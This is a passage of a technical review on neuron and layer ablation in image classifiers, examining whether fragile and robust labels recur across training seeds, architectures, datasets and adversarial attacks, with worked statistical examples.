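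Saying that the labels are stable across runs can mean that neurons with similar responses get the same label, that each run has a similar share of fragile neurons, or that the same measurable property predicts which neurons are fragile. Any one of these can be true without the others. A recurring share is the weakest evidence of stability because it depends only on how the accuracy drops are distributed. Two runs could each have 37% fragile kernels even if the fragile kernels detected edges in one run and colors in the other.

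### How much agreement is more than chance?

Suppose two runs each have 24 fragile kernels out of 64, and an experimenter pairs every kernel in one run with a kernel in the other. If the labels were unrelated, each fragile kernel in the first run would have a 24 in 64 chance of a fragile partner, so we would expect $24\times24/64=9$ pairs in which both kernels are fragile.

The Jaccard index divides the number of pairs in which both kernels are fragile by the number in which at least one is. For 9 shared kernels, it is

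$$J=\frac{9}{24+24-9}=\frac{9}{39}\approx0.23.$$

If the runs instead share 15 fragile kernels, the index is $15/33\approx0.45$. If the labels were unrelated, only about one in 600 pairings would share 15 or more, so this overlap would be good evidence of some stability.

But the Jaccard index depends on which label the experimenter counts. Each run has 40 robust kernels, so chance alone would give $40\times40/64=25$ shared ones and an index of $25/55$, which is also about 0.45. The same value therefore indicates clear agreement for the fragile label but none beyond chance for the robust one. The chance level that Chen and colleagues give for their weight rankings also grows with the size of the sets, from 10% for the top tenths of two rankings to 50% for the top halves.

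Cohen's kappa subtracts chance and gives the same value for both labels. With 15 shared fragile kernels, the pairs are distributed as follows:

| | Fragile in run B | Robust in run B |
|---|---|---|
| Fragile in run A | 15 | 9 |
| Robust in run A | 9 | 31 |

The runs agree on 46 of the 64 pairs, or 71.9%. Unrelated labels with the same shares would agree on $(24/64)^2+(40/64)^2=53.1\%$. Kappa is the excess over chance as a fraction of the largest possible excess:

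$$\kappa=\frac{0.719-0.531}{1-0.531}=0.40.$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement at the chance level. Even a single network doesn't reach 1 when an experimenter labels its kernels separately on two halves of the test images. If the kappa between those halves were 0.60, a kappa of 0.40 between runs would be two thirds of the practical maximum. A rank correlation between the accuracy drops of paired kernels would avoid the threshold and use more of the data.

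### Pairing neurons by their responses

These calculations depend on a good pairing. Li and colleagues trained four AlexNets on ImageNet that differed only in their random starting weights. The four reached almost identical accuracies, between 58.65% and 58.84%. The researchers ran the validation images through each network and calculated the correlation between the outputs of every neuron in one network and every neuron in the same layer of another:

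$$c_{ij}=\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(X_i-\mu_i)(Y_j-\mu_j)\right]}{\sigma_i\,\sigma_j}.$$

Here $X_i$ is the output of neuron $i$ in the first network and $Y_j$ the output of neuron $j$ in the second, with means $\mu$ and standard deviations $\sigma$. For convolutional layers, the average covers positions within each image as well as the images. Doubling a neuron's output leaves the correlation unchanged. As a check, the researchers repeated the pairing with mutual information, which also detects nonlinear dependence. Seven of the eight best pairs in the first layer stayed the same.

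There are several ways to turn the correlations into pairs. Suppose two runs have three neurons each, with these correlations:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| A3 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

The simplest method, called semi-matching, pairs each neuron in run A with the neuron in run B that it correlates with most, and allows several neurons to share a partner. It pairs both A1 and A2 with B1. One-to-one matching uses each neuron only once and maximizes the total correlation. It pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, because 0.30 + 0.90 is more than 0.95 + 0.20. A1 is therefore paired with B2 at a correlation of 0.30, even though its correlation with B1 is 0.95. Both methods pair A3 with B3.

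Li and colleagues found that the two methods agreed for most neurons in their networks, but where the methods differed, the one-to-one partner was often a much worse match. They suggest that this happens because networks use different numbers of neurons for the same job. If one network uses six neurons to represent faces and another uses five, one of the six will be paired with an almost unrelated neuron.

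The fragile and robust labels could therefore disagree between runs even when both networks use the same feature. A1 and A2 both correlate so strongly with B1 that their correlation with each other must be at least 0.72. Removing either one may do no harm in run A because the other remains, which would make both robust. Run B has only B1 for that feature, so removing it would probably do harm, which would make B1 fragile. Low agreement between labels could thus reflect different amounts of redundancy rather than different features. Removing A1 and A2 together would help to distinguish the two explanations.

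A stricter method keeps only mutual best partners, which in this example would leave A2 unmatched. *Rosetta Neurons* (2023) uses a looser version to match neurons between an image generator and several image classifiers. Two neurons match if each is among the other's five nearest neighbors, measured on 1,600 generated images. The method also groups similar neurons within the generator, because several may respond to edges or faces. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) gives examples of such matches at several model sizes, including some between image generators and image encoders. Both papers compare different models rather than repeated runs of one design, so they provide a matching method but no evidence about seeds.

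### How many neurons have a counterpart

In the AlexNets, the share of neurons with a counterpart was highest in the first layer and fell sharply after it. Li and colleagues counted the neurons in one network that had no partner in another with a correlation above 0.5:

| Convolutional layer | Neurons | Share without a match |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 17% |
| 2 | 256 | 37% |
| 3 | 384 | 63% |
| 4 | 384 | 92% |
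| 5 | 256 | 75% |

A correlation of 0.5 is a modest requirement, since one neuron's output then accounts for only a quarter of the variance in the other's, yet more than nine in ten neurons in the fourth layer did not meet it. Comparing fragile labels neuron by neuron is therefore most practical in the first layer, which is the layer the 2021 researchers labelled. Even there, if a ResNet behaved like these AlexNets, about 11 of its 64 kernels would have no usable partner. An experimenter should report those kernels' labels separately, because forcing them into pairs would pull the agreement towards chance.

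A neuron with no one-to-one match in another network may still correspond to a small group of neurons there. Li and colleagues predicted each first-layer neuron in one network from a weighted sum of neurons in another, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. Each prediction needed an average of 4.7 neurons, although the prediction error rose from 0.170 without the penalty to 0.235. In the second layer, predictions from an average of 2.5 neurons came close to the unpenalized result. Predictions for the deeper layers were poor even without the penalty, and the researchers could not fully explain why. In the early layers, the function of a fragile kernel in one run may therefore be spread over several kernels in another, each less important.

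Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, compared sets of neurons by the spaces their outputs span. Two sets match perfectly if weighted sums of each can reproduce the other. By this measure, the same convolutional layers trained from different starting weights were less alike than researchers commonly expected. Some differences between runs therefore remain even when neurons are compared in groups.

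None of these comparisons involved removing neurons. Li and colleagues suggested, as future work, testing how performance changes when the rare neurons with no close counterpart are removed. Those neurons could be robust, if they are imperfect features that training never corrected, or fragile, if they are useful features that happened to emerge in only one run.

### Controlling for weight norm

If kernels paired across two training runs are often both fragile, this could be explained more simply by their weight norms than by the networks relearning the same essential features. In the AlexNet experiments of *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, neurons with larger norms tended to cause larger accuracy drops when ablated. If the pairing also tends to match large-norm kernels with each other, their labels will agree more often than chance predicts, whatever the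 kernels detect.

For example, say each run has 32 kernels with large norms, of which 20 are fragile, and 32 with small norms, of which 4 are fragile. If the pairing matches large with large and small with small but is otherwise random, the expected number of shared fragile kernels is

$$\frac{20\times20}{32}+\frac{4\times4}{32}=12.5+0.5=13.$$

The two runs share 15 kernels, which is far above the original chance level of 9 but only 2 above the new level of 13, and a difference of 2 could easily be luck. Most of the apparent stability would come from large kernels mattering more in both runs.

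To control for this, the experimenter can shuffle the partners among kernels of similar norm, count the shared fragile kernels after each shuffle, and check whether the real pairing gives a higher count than nearly all the shuffles. If the network uses batch normalization, the experimenter should multiply the weights by $\gamma/\sqrt{\sigma^2+c}$ before adding up their absolute values, to account for the rescaling. It is not yet known whether well-matched neurons have larger norms than poorly matched ones, but the control takes little computation, so it could be included without settling that question first.

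### Predictors that carry over to new runs

A rule for predicting fragility can be tested across networks without matching their neurons, because it applies within each network separately. Meyes and colleagues tested their weight-change measure in 20 further digit classifiers with different starting weights. For each network, they correlated the p-value from the weight-change test with the accuracy drop across the 20 first-layer neurons. A low p-value indicates a clear change in the weights, so the expected correlation is negative. They calculated an ordinary and a rank correlation for each network, and 38 of the 40 coefficients fit the trend. The two exceptions were ordinary correlations.

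This is the best evidence that something about fragility recurs across seeds, although it comes from a very small network trained on an easy dataset. It also concerns only the order of the neurons within a network, so two runs could follow the same trend and still differ in how many neurons are fragile or in which parts of the digits those neurons respond to.

The relationship between neurons and classes varied more. For each digit, Meyes and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of the drops in class accuracy across a network's 20 neurons. A high value means the network relies on some neurons much more than others to recognize that digit. Averaged over the 20 networks, the values for 1 and 4 were much higher than for 2. But individual networks often departed from this average, and the researchers concluded that the pattern is largely unique to each network. A single run therefore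 can't show which digits generally depend on a few neurons.

*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* tested whether a neuron's other properties predict which class loses the most accuracy when that neuron is removed. The researchers trained five AlexNets on the 365 scene classes from different starting weights and removed the neurons in the fifth convolutional layer one at a time. They then fitted a logistic regression on the neurons of three networks and tested it on the other two.

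Class selectivity correctly predicted the worst-hit class for 195 of the 512 neurons (38.08%). The correlation between a neuron's output and each class's predicted probability was correct for 196 (38.28%), and concept alignment, which measures how well a neuron's active regions overlap with human-labelled objects and textures, was correct for 198 (38.67%). Averaging the three predictions gave 200 correct answers (39.06%). These differences are too small to show that any method is better than the others, but all four did far better than random guessing among 365 classes, which would be right about 0.3% of the time.

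The link between what a neuron responds to and which class it supports therefore carries over to networks trained with new seeds. The true rate might be higher than 39%, because when removing a neuron does little damage, which class loses the most accuracy is partly chance. But the regression predicts only which class loses the most accuracy, not how much it loses. It would make the same prediction whether removing the neuron lowered that class's accuracy by 3 points or by 50, so it does not predict whether a neuron is fragile.

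### An average over three runs

Layers are much easier than neurons to compare across runs, because the third layer of one ResNet-18 is in the same position as the third layer of another. Pravin and colleagues averaged their scores over three training runs, which would be enough for a small test of whether layers keep their labels, but they don't report how much the scores varied between runs. The standard deviations in the paper come from a separate experiment on retraining.

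Suppose a layer scores −0.06, +0.01 and −0.04 in the three runs. The average is −0.03, which makes the layer fragile at a tolerance of 0.02, although it was robust in one run. The standard deviation is 0.036, and with only three runs, a 95% confidence interval for the average extends from about −0.12 to +0.06, which includes fragile, robust and antifragile values. Scores of −0.031, −0.030 and −0.029 would have the same average, but the label would be much more secure.

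Averaging can also make the labels look more stable over epochs than they are. Random fluctuations in individual runs partly cancel, so the averaged score can change smoothly while the label in each run switches back and forth. Reporting the three scores for each layer and checkpoint would settle both questions without new training.

### Moving a pruning mask to another run

Pruning research offers related evidence about individual weights. A pruning mask lists the weights that a network keeps. The lottery ticket hypothesis is that a network contains a small set of weights that can match the full network's accuracy when trained on its own. If a weight's importance depended only on its position in the network, a mask from one run would work with any starting weights.

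Adnan, Jain and colleagues (2025) report in *Sparse Training from Random Initialization* that a mask found in one training run does not work well when training starts from new weights. They attribute this to neurons appearing in a different order. Suppose a mask keeps most of kernel 12 because that kernel detects edges in the first run. If the edge detector is kernel 40 in the new run, the mask keeps the wrong kernel. The researchers reordered the mask to match the solution that the new run was heading towards. In tests with VGG11, ResNet20 and ResNet50 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, networks trained with the reordered mask classified new images significantly better than networks trained with the original one.

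This result suggests that some of the pattern of important weights recurs, but in a different order. It is indirect evidence about fragile neurons, because the researchers trained the network after removing the weights, so the remaining weights could adapt. A mask can also keep a few weights in every kernel, so it doesn't necessarily show which whole kernels the network needs. The improvement could partly come from keeping the right number of weights in each kernel, even if the mask kept the wrong ones. A mask with the same number of weights per kernel, chosen at random, would test that explanation.

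### A direct test appears to be missing

No published study appears to have labelled neurons as fragile or robust in several runs of an image classifier, matched the neurons across runs and compared their labels. Such a study would be computationally feasible. Removing each of the 64 first-layer kernels in turn from ten ResNet-18s and testing each altered network on 10,000 images would take 6.4 million classifications, slightly more than scoring every layer of one ResNet-18 by synaptic filtering. The ten runs would give 45 pairs of networks, but each network would appear in nine of them, so the uncertainty estimate would have to be based on the ten independent runs, not the 45 pairs.

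The study with the closest design used language models. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) compared five separately trained copies of GPT-2 Small. They found that about 5% of neurons had a close counterpart in another copy, and that over 80% of these still had one at later checkpoints. They report that zeroing all the neurons with counterparts changed the model's predictions far more than zeroing all the others, which is surprising because the others made up about 95% of the total. However, they did not control for weight norm.

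## Whether the pattern holds across architectures and datasets

Fragile and robust labels could carry over to another dataset in two ways, which need separate experiments. In one, the experimenter keeps a trained network, removes its neurons as before and measures the accuracy drops on different images. The weights and kernel numbers stay the same, so any change in the labels must come from the images. In the other, the experimenter trains a new network on the other dataset and labels its neurons from scratch, so part of any difference could be ordinary variation between training runs.

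The studies that introduced the labels trained new networks, which any comparison of architectures requires. *Adversarial Robustness in Deep Learning* trained each ResNet separately on MNIST and CIFAR10, and Pravin and colleagues did the same with their three datasets. Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, also trained new networks, but they reset whole layers instead of removing neurons. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, kept the network and changed the images, but they selected neurons by their relevance to a class rather than by accuracy drop.

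### More fragile kernels in larger ResNets

Among the three ResNets in the 2021 study, larger networks had more first-layer kernels that stayed fragile at every length of training on CIFAR10. The researchers describe no such trend for MNIST. They had expected the increase on CIFAR10 because they think more complex networks learn a dataset's important features faster. Ojha later stated as a general finding that larger networks have proportionally more fragile neurons.

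The evidence covers only first-layer kernels, since the researchers labelled no others. All three standard networks have 64 kernels in that layer, so a higher count there is also a higher share. But those 64 are only 1.3% of all the kernels in a ResNet-18 and 0.24% of those in a ResNet-50.

The mean-accuracy rule could also produce the trend without any kernel becoming more important. Here are two invented first layers that differ only in their two most damaging removals:

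| | Smaller network | Larger network |
|---|---|---|
| Drop for each of 40 kernels | 0.2 points | 0.2 points |
| Drop for each of 22 kernels | 1 point | 1 point |
| Drop for each of 2 kernels | 20 points | 10 points |
| Average drop | 1.09 points | 0.78 points |
| Fragile kernels | 2 | 24 |

Removing any one kernel does no more damage in the larger network than in the smaller one, yet the larger network has twelve times as many fragile kernels. Its two worst drops are half as large, which lowers the average drop enough that the drops for 22 more kernels exceed it. With a fixed tolerance of 2 points, each network would have two fragile kernels. Real networks could behave like this if the later layers of a deeper network made up for part of the worst losses.

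Counting only the kernels that stay fragile exaggerates any difference between networks in the share of fragile kernels. If a quarter of the kernels were fragile at each of three lengths of training and the labels were independent, one kernel in 64 would be fragile all three times. If half were fragile each time, eight in 64 would be. Doubling the share would therefore multiply the count by eight, even though the labels were no more persistent than chance in either network. If faster learning explains the difference, as the researchers suggest, a kernel that is fragile early in training should be more likely to stay fragile in a larger network. Comparing how often fragile kernels stay fragile in each of the three networks would test this.

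For both an MNIST network and a CIFAR10 network, the paper reports that 37% of kernels are fragile and that the attacks on 89% of images fell mainly on those kernels. Two identical pairs of figures from such different networks suggest a mistake in one of the passages, so they can't settle whether the share of fragile kernels is the same on both datasets.

### Four networks on three datasets

Pravin and colleagues compared twelve combinations of architecture and dataset, with three training runs for each. Their scores describe layers and whole networks, so the results can't confirm or contradict the 2021 labels for kernels.

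They report that the first convolutional layer and the final linear layer were fragile in all twelve, on both clean and attacked images. (The standard SqueezeNet has no linear layer. A last convolution produces its class scores, so this is presumably the layer they mean.) The labels of the layers in between varied. The researchers point to these datasets as examples of each label:

| Network | Fragile layers | Robust layers | Antifragile layers |
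|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Tiny ImageNet | CIFAR10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, CIFAR10 |
| ResNet-50 | none singled out | Tiny ImageNet | all three |
| SqueezeNet | all three | MNIST, CIFAR10 | none |
| ShuffleNet | Tiny ImageNet | CIFAR10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, CIFAR10 |

Three of the four networks have antifragile layers on MNIST and on CIFAR10, but only ResNet-50 has any on Tiny ImageNet. This may be because a harder task leaves a network with fewer spare weights. But guessing raises the scores much more on the two ten-class datasets, so some layers could lose the antifragile label on Tiny ImageNet even if the network depends on them no more there.

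The fragility of the first and last layers may come from how these networks are wired. In a ResNet, every convolution between those two layers has a parallel path, so only the first and last layers carry all the information about the image. If this explains their fragility, other layers without a parallel path should be fragile too. ShuffleNet has such a layer just before its final one. SqueezeNet has several, because each of its blocks begins with a narrow "squeeze" convolution and the standard version has no shortcuts around them. SqueezeNet also has no batch normalization, so an emptied layer passes on fewer leftover constants. Both features could explain why the researchers found fragile layers in SqueezeNet on every dataset and antifragile layers on none.

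With whole-network filtering, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 each had similar scores on CIFAR10 and Tiny ImageNet throughout the 100 epochs. Ojha adds that the two architectures scored similarly to each other, which he attributes to their similar design. ShuffleNet's scores on MNIST differed from its scores on the other datasets. During training on Tiny ImageNet, ShuffleNet's scores changed from fragile to antifragile and SqueezeNet's moved towards zero, so a comparison between datasets can also depend on which epoch the experimenter chooses.

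### How far "invariant" fits

Pravin and colleagues call these characteristics "invariant" across datasets and, for a given dataset, across architectures. They base this claim on comparing plots. They report no statistical test of the similarity and no error estimates for the scores, so a reader can't tell how large a difference would have counted against the claim.

The pattern is most consistent in the first and last layers, where the same label recurs in all twelve combinations of network and dataset, though the scores behind it may differ. The ResNets' whole-network scores are similar on two of the three datasets. Guessing should raise the CIFAR10 scores above those on Tiny ImageNet, so a close match could mean that the networks' responses to losing weights differed in the opposite direction. ShuffleNet and SqueezeNet are counterexamples to any general claim that a network keeps its label.

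Ojha also reports that the same layer has similar "learning landscapes" on different datasets. These landscapes map accuracy at every filtering threshold and saved epoch. Some similarity is inevitable. Under the high-pass filter, for example, accuracy starts at the intact network's level, usually falls steeply in the middle of the range, where most weights lie, and ends at the level of a network with an empty layer. Even unrelated layers could therefore have similar landscapes. To show that the similarity is specific to the layer, the researchers would have to find that layer 7's landscape on CIFAR10 is closer to its landscape on Tiny ImageNet than to that of layer 8 or 12.

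A rank correlation between layer scores on two datasets could replace much of the visual comparison. ResNet-18 has 21 layers with weights to filter, and if these were independent, a correlation above about 0.43 would be statistically significant. It would be better to compare the correlation with that between two training runs on the same dataset. If two CIFAR10 runs correlated at 0.8, and a CIFAR10 run correlated with a Tiny ImageNet run at 0.75, changing the dataset would have added little to the ordinary variation between runs. If the second correlation were 0.3, most of the pattern would depend on the data.

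The layers are unlikely to be independent, however. Pravin and colleagues describe "periodic" robustness in all four architectures, which probably means that the scores rise and fall regularly with depth. ResNet-50 repeats a block of three convolutions 16 times, so a convolution's place in its block may affect its score more than its depth does. That would be a real architectural pattern and could recur on any dataset. An experimenter could test for it by comparing the average scores of the first, second and third convolutions across all blocks.

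### Two deep layers in VGG-19

Meyes and colleagues removed groups of neurons from one VGG-19 network with batch normalization, already trained on ImageNet. The standard VGG-19 has 16 convolutional layers and no shortcuts. For each filter in a layer, they zeroed that filter and those with the most similar weights, in groups that made up 1%, 5%, 10% or 25% of the layer. They then averaged the accuracy drops over all the groups in that layer.

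Layers 33 and 46 mattered much more than the rest. The numbering appears to include the normalization, ReLU and pooling steps, which would make these two the 11th and 15th of the 16 convolutional layers. They stood out most clearly when the researchers removed 10% of the filters. At 25%, the drops grew considerably in layers 7, 17 and 20 but hardly changed in layer 40. The ranking of layers therefore depends partly on the share of filters removed.

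The researchers had expected the layers nearest the input to matter most, because those layers detect general features that many classes share. They suggest that other layers duplicate the information in the early layers but not the information in layers 33 and 46. Duplication within a layer is a less likely explanation, because grouping similar filters tends to remove near-copies together. But a layer of 64 filters loses only about six at the 10% level, and the other 58 may still include enough edge and color detectors.

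Batch normalization could also have affected the ranking. Unless the researchers changed the normalization step after each convolution, a zeroed filter could still pass on a nonzero constant, which may have been larger in some layers than in others. Zeroing the channels after the ReLU instead would show whether layers 33 and 46 still stand out.

Neurons in the same layer also differ widely, which the average does not show. When the researchers removed 25% of the filters from layer 46 in five copies of the network, top-5 accuracy varied by up to 30 points depending on which filters they removed. A layer can matter a great deal on average and still contain many filters that could be removed with little effect.

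### Resetting a layer instead of emptying it

Zhang and colleagues trained networks on MNIST, CIFAR10 or ImageNet, then damaged them by replacing the weights of one layer at a time, without further training. In re-initialization, they restored the random values the layer had before training. In re-randomization, they drew new random values from the same distribution. They call a layer ambient if the replacement makes a negligible difference to test error, and critical otherwise. They set no numerical threshold because the contrast between the two kinds of layer was usually sharp.

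In a small fully connected network trained on MNIST, only the first layer was critical when layers were reset to their starting weights. The others worked almost as well after a reset. Wider networks tolerated resets better on average across five random starts. This trend was weaker on CIFAR10, which is harder to classify. A layer's robustness had no obvious connection to how far its weights had moved during training, so the weight-change measure that Meyes and colleagues used to predict which neurons matter may not work for layers.

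VGG networks trained on CIFAR10 were also most sensitive near the input, although more of their layers were critical. In ResNets, critical layers were spread through the network. The first block of each ResNet stage changes the size of the channels, so its shortcut can't pass the signal on unchanged. These first blocks tended to be more sensitive than the blocks after them, so the pattern within each stage somewhat resembled the pattern across a VGG network.

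For the remaining blocks, the researchers report the average error after resetting one block to its starting weights:

| Network | Dataset | Intact error | Average error after a reset | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | CIFAR10 | 8.40% | 9.77% | 1.37 points |
| ResNet-101 | CIFAR10 | 8.53% | 8.87% | 0.34 points |
| ResNet-152 | CIFAR10 | 8.54% | 8.74% | 0.20 points |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 34.74% | 38.54% | 3.80 points |
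| ResNet-101 | ImageNet | 32.78% | 33.84% | 1.06 points |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 31.74% | 32.42% | 0.68 points |

The increase is about three times as large on ImageNet as on CIFAR10 for each architecture, and it shrinks as the network gets deeper. Some decline is expected, because the averages cover 12 blocks in ResNet-50 and 46 in ResNet-152, so each block is a smaller part of the deeper network. But on CIFAR10 the increase falls nearly sevenfold from ResNet-50 to ResNet-152, while the number of blocks grows less than fourfold. Some blocks also differ greatly from the average. In ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the standard deviation between blocks was 5.36 points, which is larger than the average increase.

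This is the clearest evidence that a layer's importance depends on both architecture and data. The size trend is the opposite of Ojha's statement about larger networks, but the two results don't directly contradict each other, because a deeper network could depend less on each block and still have more first-layer kernels below the mean.

The researchers also trained ResNets without any of the blocks in those averages. On CIFAR10, the error was 9.23%, only 0.69 points above that of the full ResNet-152. On ImageNet, it was 41.50%, almost 10 points above that of the full network. These smaller networks could adapt during training, so the differences don't measure accuracy drops from ablation, but they suggest that the extra blocks help much more on ImageNet.

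The same trend with size appears outside image classification. *Exploring Heterogeneous Characteristics of Layers in ASR Models for More Efficient Training* (2021) reports that larger speech recognition models had more ambient layers. The difference between ambient and critical layers became clear only late in training. Comparing a network trained briefly on one dataset with one trained fully on another could therefore exaggerate the dataset's effect.

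### One layer, three kinds of damage

The methods disagree most clearly about the final layer. Pravin and colleagues found it fragile in every combination they tested. Zhang and colleagues found that it could tolerate being reset to its initial weights, but not being given new random ones.

A miniature final layer shows how both can be right. It receives two features, A and B, and calculates a score for "cat" and a score for "dog". Before training, the cat score is 0.3A + 0.1B and the dog score is 0.1A + 0.3B. These random weights already favor A for cats and B for dogs, so the earlier layers learn to make A high on cats and B high on dogs. Training also changes the final weights, to 0.6A − 0.2B for cat and −0.2A + 0.6B for dog. On a picture of a cat, A is 4 and B is 1:

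| Weights in the final layer | Cat score | Dog score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 2.2 | −0.2 | cat |
| Starting weights restored | 1.3 | 0.7 | cat |
| New random weights, with A and B swapped | 0.7 | 1.3 | dog |
| All zero | 0 | 0 | tie |

The starting weights still work because the earlier layers learned to fit them. They did not learn to fit the new random weights, although these have the same sizes. If the final layer's weights are all zero, no information about the image reaches the scores, so the network can only guess.

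*Rethinking the Value of Transformer Components* (2020) describes returning a layer to its starting weights as a relaxation of setting them to zero, because the starting weights average zero. This fits the final layer, where random weights can still pass on a signal. In a block with a shortcut, however, random weights may do more damage than zeros. Zeroing the main path can leave the shortcut's signal untouched, while random weights add noise to it.

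Batch normalization also complicates resets. Zhang and colleagues got most of their results from networks without it. When they added it, the contrast between critical and ambient layers remained. But in ResNet-50, resetting many layers to the weights they had after one epoch did more damage than resetting them to their starting weights. The speech study found that batch normalization made models less tolerant of both kinds of reset. One likely reason is that the stored means and variances match the trained weights and no longer suit the layer's output after a reset.

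The result also depends on how much of the network is reset at once. Zhang and colleagues treated a whole ResNet block as one unit. *The intriguing role of module criticality in the generalization of deep networks* (2019) repeated the analysis one convolution at a time in ResNet-18. The second convolution in the first block of stage 2 was critical, while resetting most of the others made no difference. A block can therefore be critical because of a single convolution. Zhang and colleagues also found that layers which were ambient on their own usually could not be reset together without hurting performance, much as two neurons can each look robust until an experimenter removes both.

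Later work made the reset gradual. The experimenter moves one layer's weights along a straight line from their starting values $\theta_0$ to their trained values $\theta_T$:

$$\theta(\alpha)=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta_T.$$

*Rethinking the Value of Transformer Components* uses a version of criticality in which a layer's value is the smallest $\alpha$ that keeps the drop in performance within a chosen limit. A layer with a value of 0.1 can go nine tenths of the way back to its starting weights, and layers with higher values can go less far.

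*What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020) applied a related measure to networks that were pretrained on other images and then trained on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays. Layers closer to the output were more critical, the reverse of the pattern in VGG networks on CIFAR10. If the starting values are the pretrained weights, resetting the first layer restores edge and texture detectors that already work for many kinds of picture. Whether a layer is classed as critical can therefore depend on its starting values, even if the final network is the same.

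These differences may also explain why the VGG results disagree. Zhang and colleagues replaced entire layers in networks trained on CIFAR10 and found the early ones most critical. Meyes and colleagues zeroed up to a quarter of each layer in a network trained on ImageNet and found two deep ones most important. Replacing a whole layer tests whether the network can work without it, whereas removing some of its filters tests how well the remaining ones can compensate. A network could depend on an early layer and still work without many of that layer's filters. But the two studies also used different datasets, so only a test of both methods on the same VGG-19 would show which difference matters.

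### New images for the same network

In a fixed network, the drop in overall accuracy from removing a neuron depends on the mix of test images, because the drop is an average over classes. Removing the AlexNet neuron that responded to beds lowered accuracy by 0.2 percentage points over 365 kinds of scene. On a test set split equally between youth hostels and bedrooms, removing it would lower accuracy by 19 points. At a tolerance of 2 points, the neuron would be classed as robust on the first set and fragile on the second.

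The effect of removing filters also depends on the layer. In VGG-19, Meyes and colleagues found that removing 10% of the filters from layers 7 and 20 hurt class 50 much more than the other four classes they plotted, while removing 10% from layer 33 hurt it less than the others. Some of this variation is sampling noise, since each class has only 50 validation images, although averaging over many groups of filters removes the noise that comes from the choice of group.

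Anani and colleagues studied how strongly a selection of neurons depends on the images used to make it. They looked for a "circuit", a set of neurons that is enough to recognize a class, for each of 100 ImageNet classes in trained networks, mainly ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. In ResNet-101 they considered 3,840 channels. A basic method scores each channel on 50 images of the class and keeps the highest-scoring share in each layer.

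Their addition was to repeat this selection 1,000 times, each time deleting every image with a probability of 60%. They keep a channel if they can show statistically that its chance of selection is above 95%, and exclude it if its chance of being left out is above 95%. Otherwise the method abstains. The result comes with a guarantee that a channel's status will survive a certain number of changes to the images, where a change is an insertion, a deletion or a replacement. With a required agreement of $\tau$ and a deletion probability of $p$, the number is

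$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p}\right\rfloor.$$

For $\tau=0.95$ and $p=0.6$, the fraction is 1.17, which rounds down to 1. The main image results are therefore guaranteed against a change to one of the 50 images. Raising $p$ to 0.99 extends the guarantee to 59 changes, but each selection then contains only 0.5 images on average. With 1,000 images per class, each selection contains about ten, and the method works well again.

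A new dataset is a much larger shift than one or even 59 changed images, so the researchers had to measure stability across datasets. They selected circuits again on four other collections: photographs with unusual poses, backgrounds or weather (OOD-CV), photographs that fool standard classifiers (ImageNet-A), blurred images (ImageNet-C) and objects from outside ImageNet's categories (ImageNet-O). They measured the overlap between the old and new circuits with the Jaccard index. Certified circuits generally overlapped more than those from the basic method, with the largest gains on OOD-CV and ImageNet-A. On ImageNet-O, results varied widely for both methods.

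Larger circuits overlap more by chance, but the certified circuits were no larger than the basic ones, so size can't explain this advantage. Part of the advantage does come from abstaining, which removes the channels most likely to change status. The comparison also used the circuit size at which certified circuits had their greatest advantage in accuracy, and OOD-CV covers only six classes.

The accuracy of the circuits is weaker evidence that they contain the right neurons. With every other channel set to zero, certified circuits in ResNet-101 classified 94% of the ImageNet-A images correctly, compared with 7% for the full network. But the researchers tested each circuit only on images of its own class, so a circuit that predicted that class for every image would score 100%.

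Anani and colleagues also report stability across 40 random seeds, with an average Jaccard index of 0.973. The seeds determine which images the procedure deletes, while the network and its weights stay the same. The result therefore shows that 1,000 repetitions are enough to make the selection reproducible, but it is not evidence that a newly trained ResNet-101 would have similar circuits.

The method never removes a single channel to measure the drop in accuracy, so none of these circuits consists of fragile neurons as the 2021 labels define them. But an experimenter could apply the same resampling to those labels with little extra computation. After the usual 64 removals in a first layer, the experimenter already has each altered network's prediction for every test image. They could draw thousands of random subsets of those predictions, apply the mean-accuracy rule to each, and keep only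 the labels that rarely change. Doing this on ordinary CIFAR10 images and again on blurred ones would show whether the same kernels stay fragile when only the images change.

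## Whether attacks disturb the fragile neurons

*Adversarial Robustness in Deep Learning* tests the idea that FGSM falls mainly on the fragile neurons by comparing how much the attack changes the outputs of fragile and robust kernels in the first convolutional layer. For each test image and its attacked version, the algorithm takes three steps:

1. Pass both images through the first layer. For each kernel $j$, measure the distance $d_j$ between its two output channels, which is the square root of the summed squared differences over all positions.
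2. Average these distances over the fragile kernels, and separately over the robust ones.
3. Count the image as attacking the fragile kernels if the fragile average is larger.

Suppose a layer has two fragile kernels with distances of 0.9 and 0.5 and three robust ones with distances of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. The fragile kernels average 0.7 and the robust ones average 0.6, so the image counts, even though the robust kernel at 0.8 changed more than the fragile kernel at 0.5.

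The main result is that fragile kernels made up 37% of the layer in a ResNet-50 but had the larger average change on about 89% of the images. The paper's results section gives both figures for an MNIST network, while its conclusion gives them for a CIFAR10 network. The two sections also define the change differently. The conclusion, like the algorithm, uses the distance between the outputs for the original and the attacked image. The results section uses the distance between the outputs of the original layer and a repaired version of it, which would measure the effect of the repair instead of the attack. The algorithm's definition is probably the intended one.

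### What the 89% counts

The 89% is the share of images on which the fragile kernels changed more on average than the robust ones, not the share of the attack that landed on the fragile 37% of kernels. It would reach 100% if the fragile average were 1.02 and the robust average 1.00 on every image. The text doesn't give the two averages, so a reader can't tell whether the fragile kernels changed 2% more than the robust ones or twice as much.

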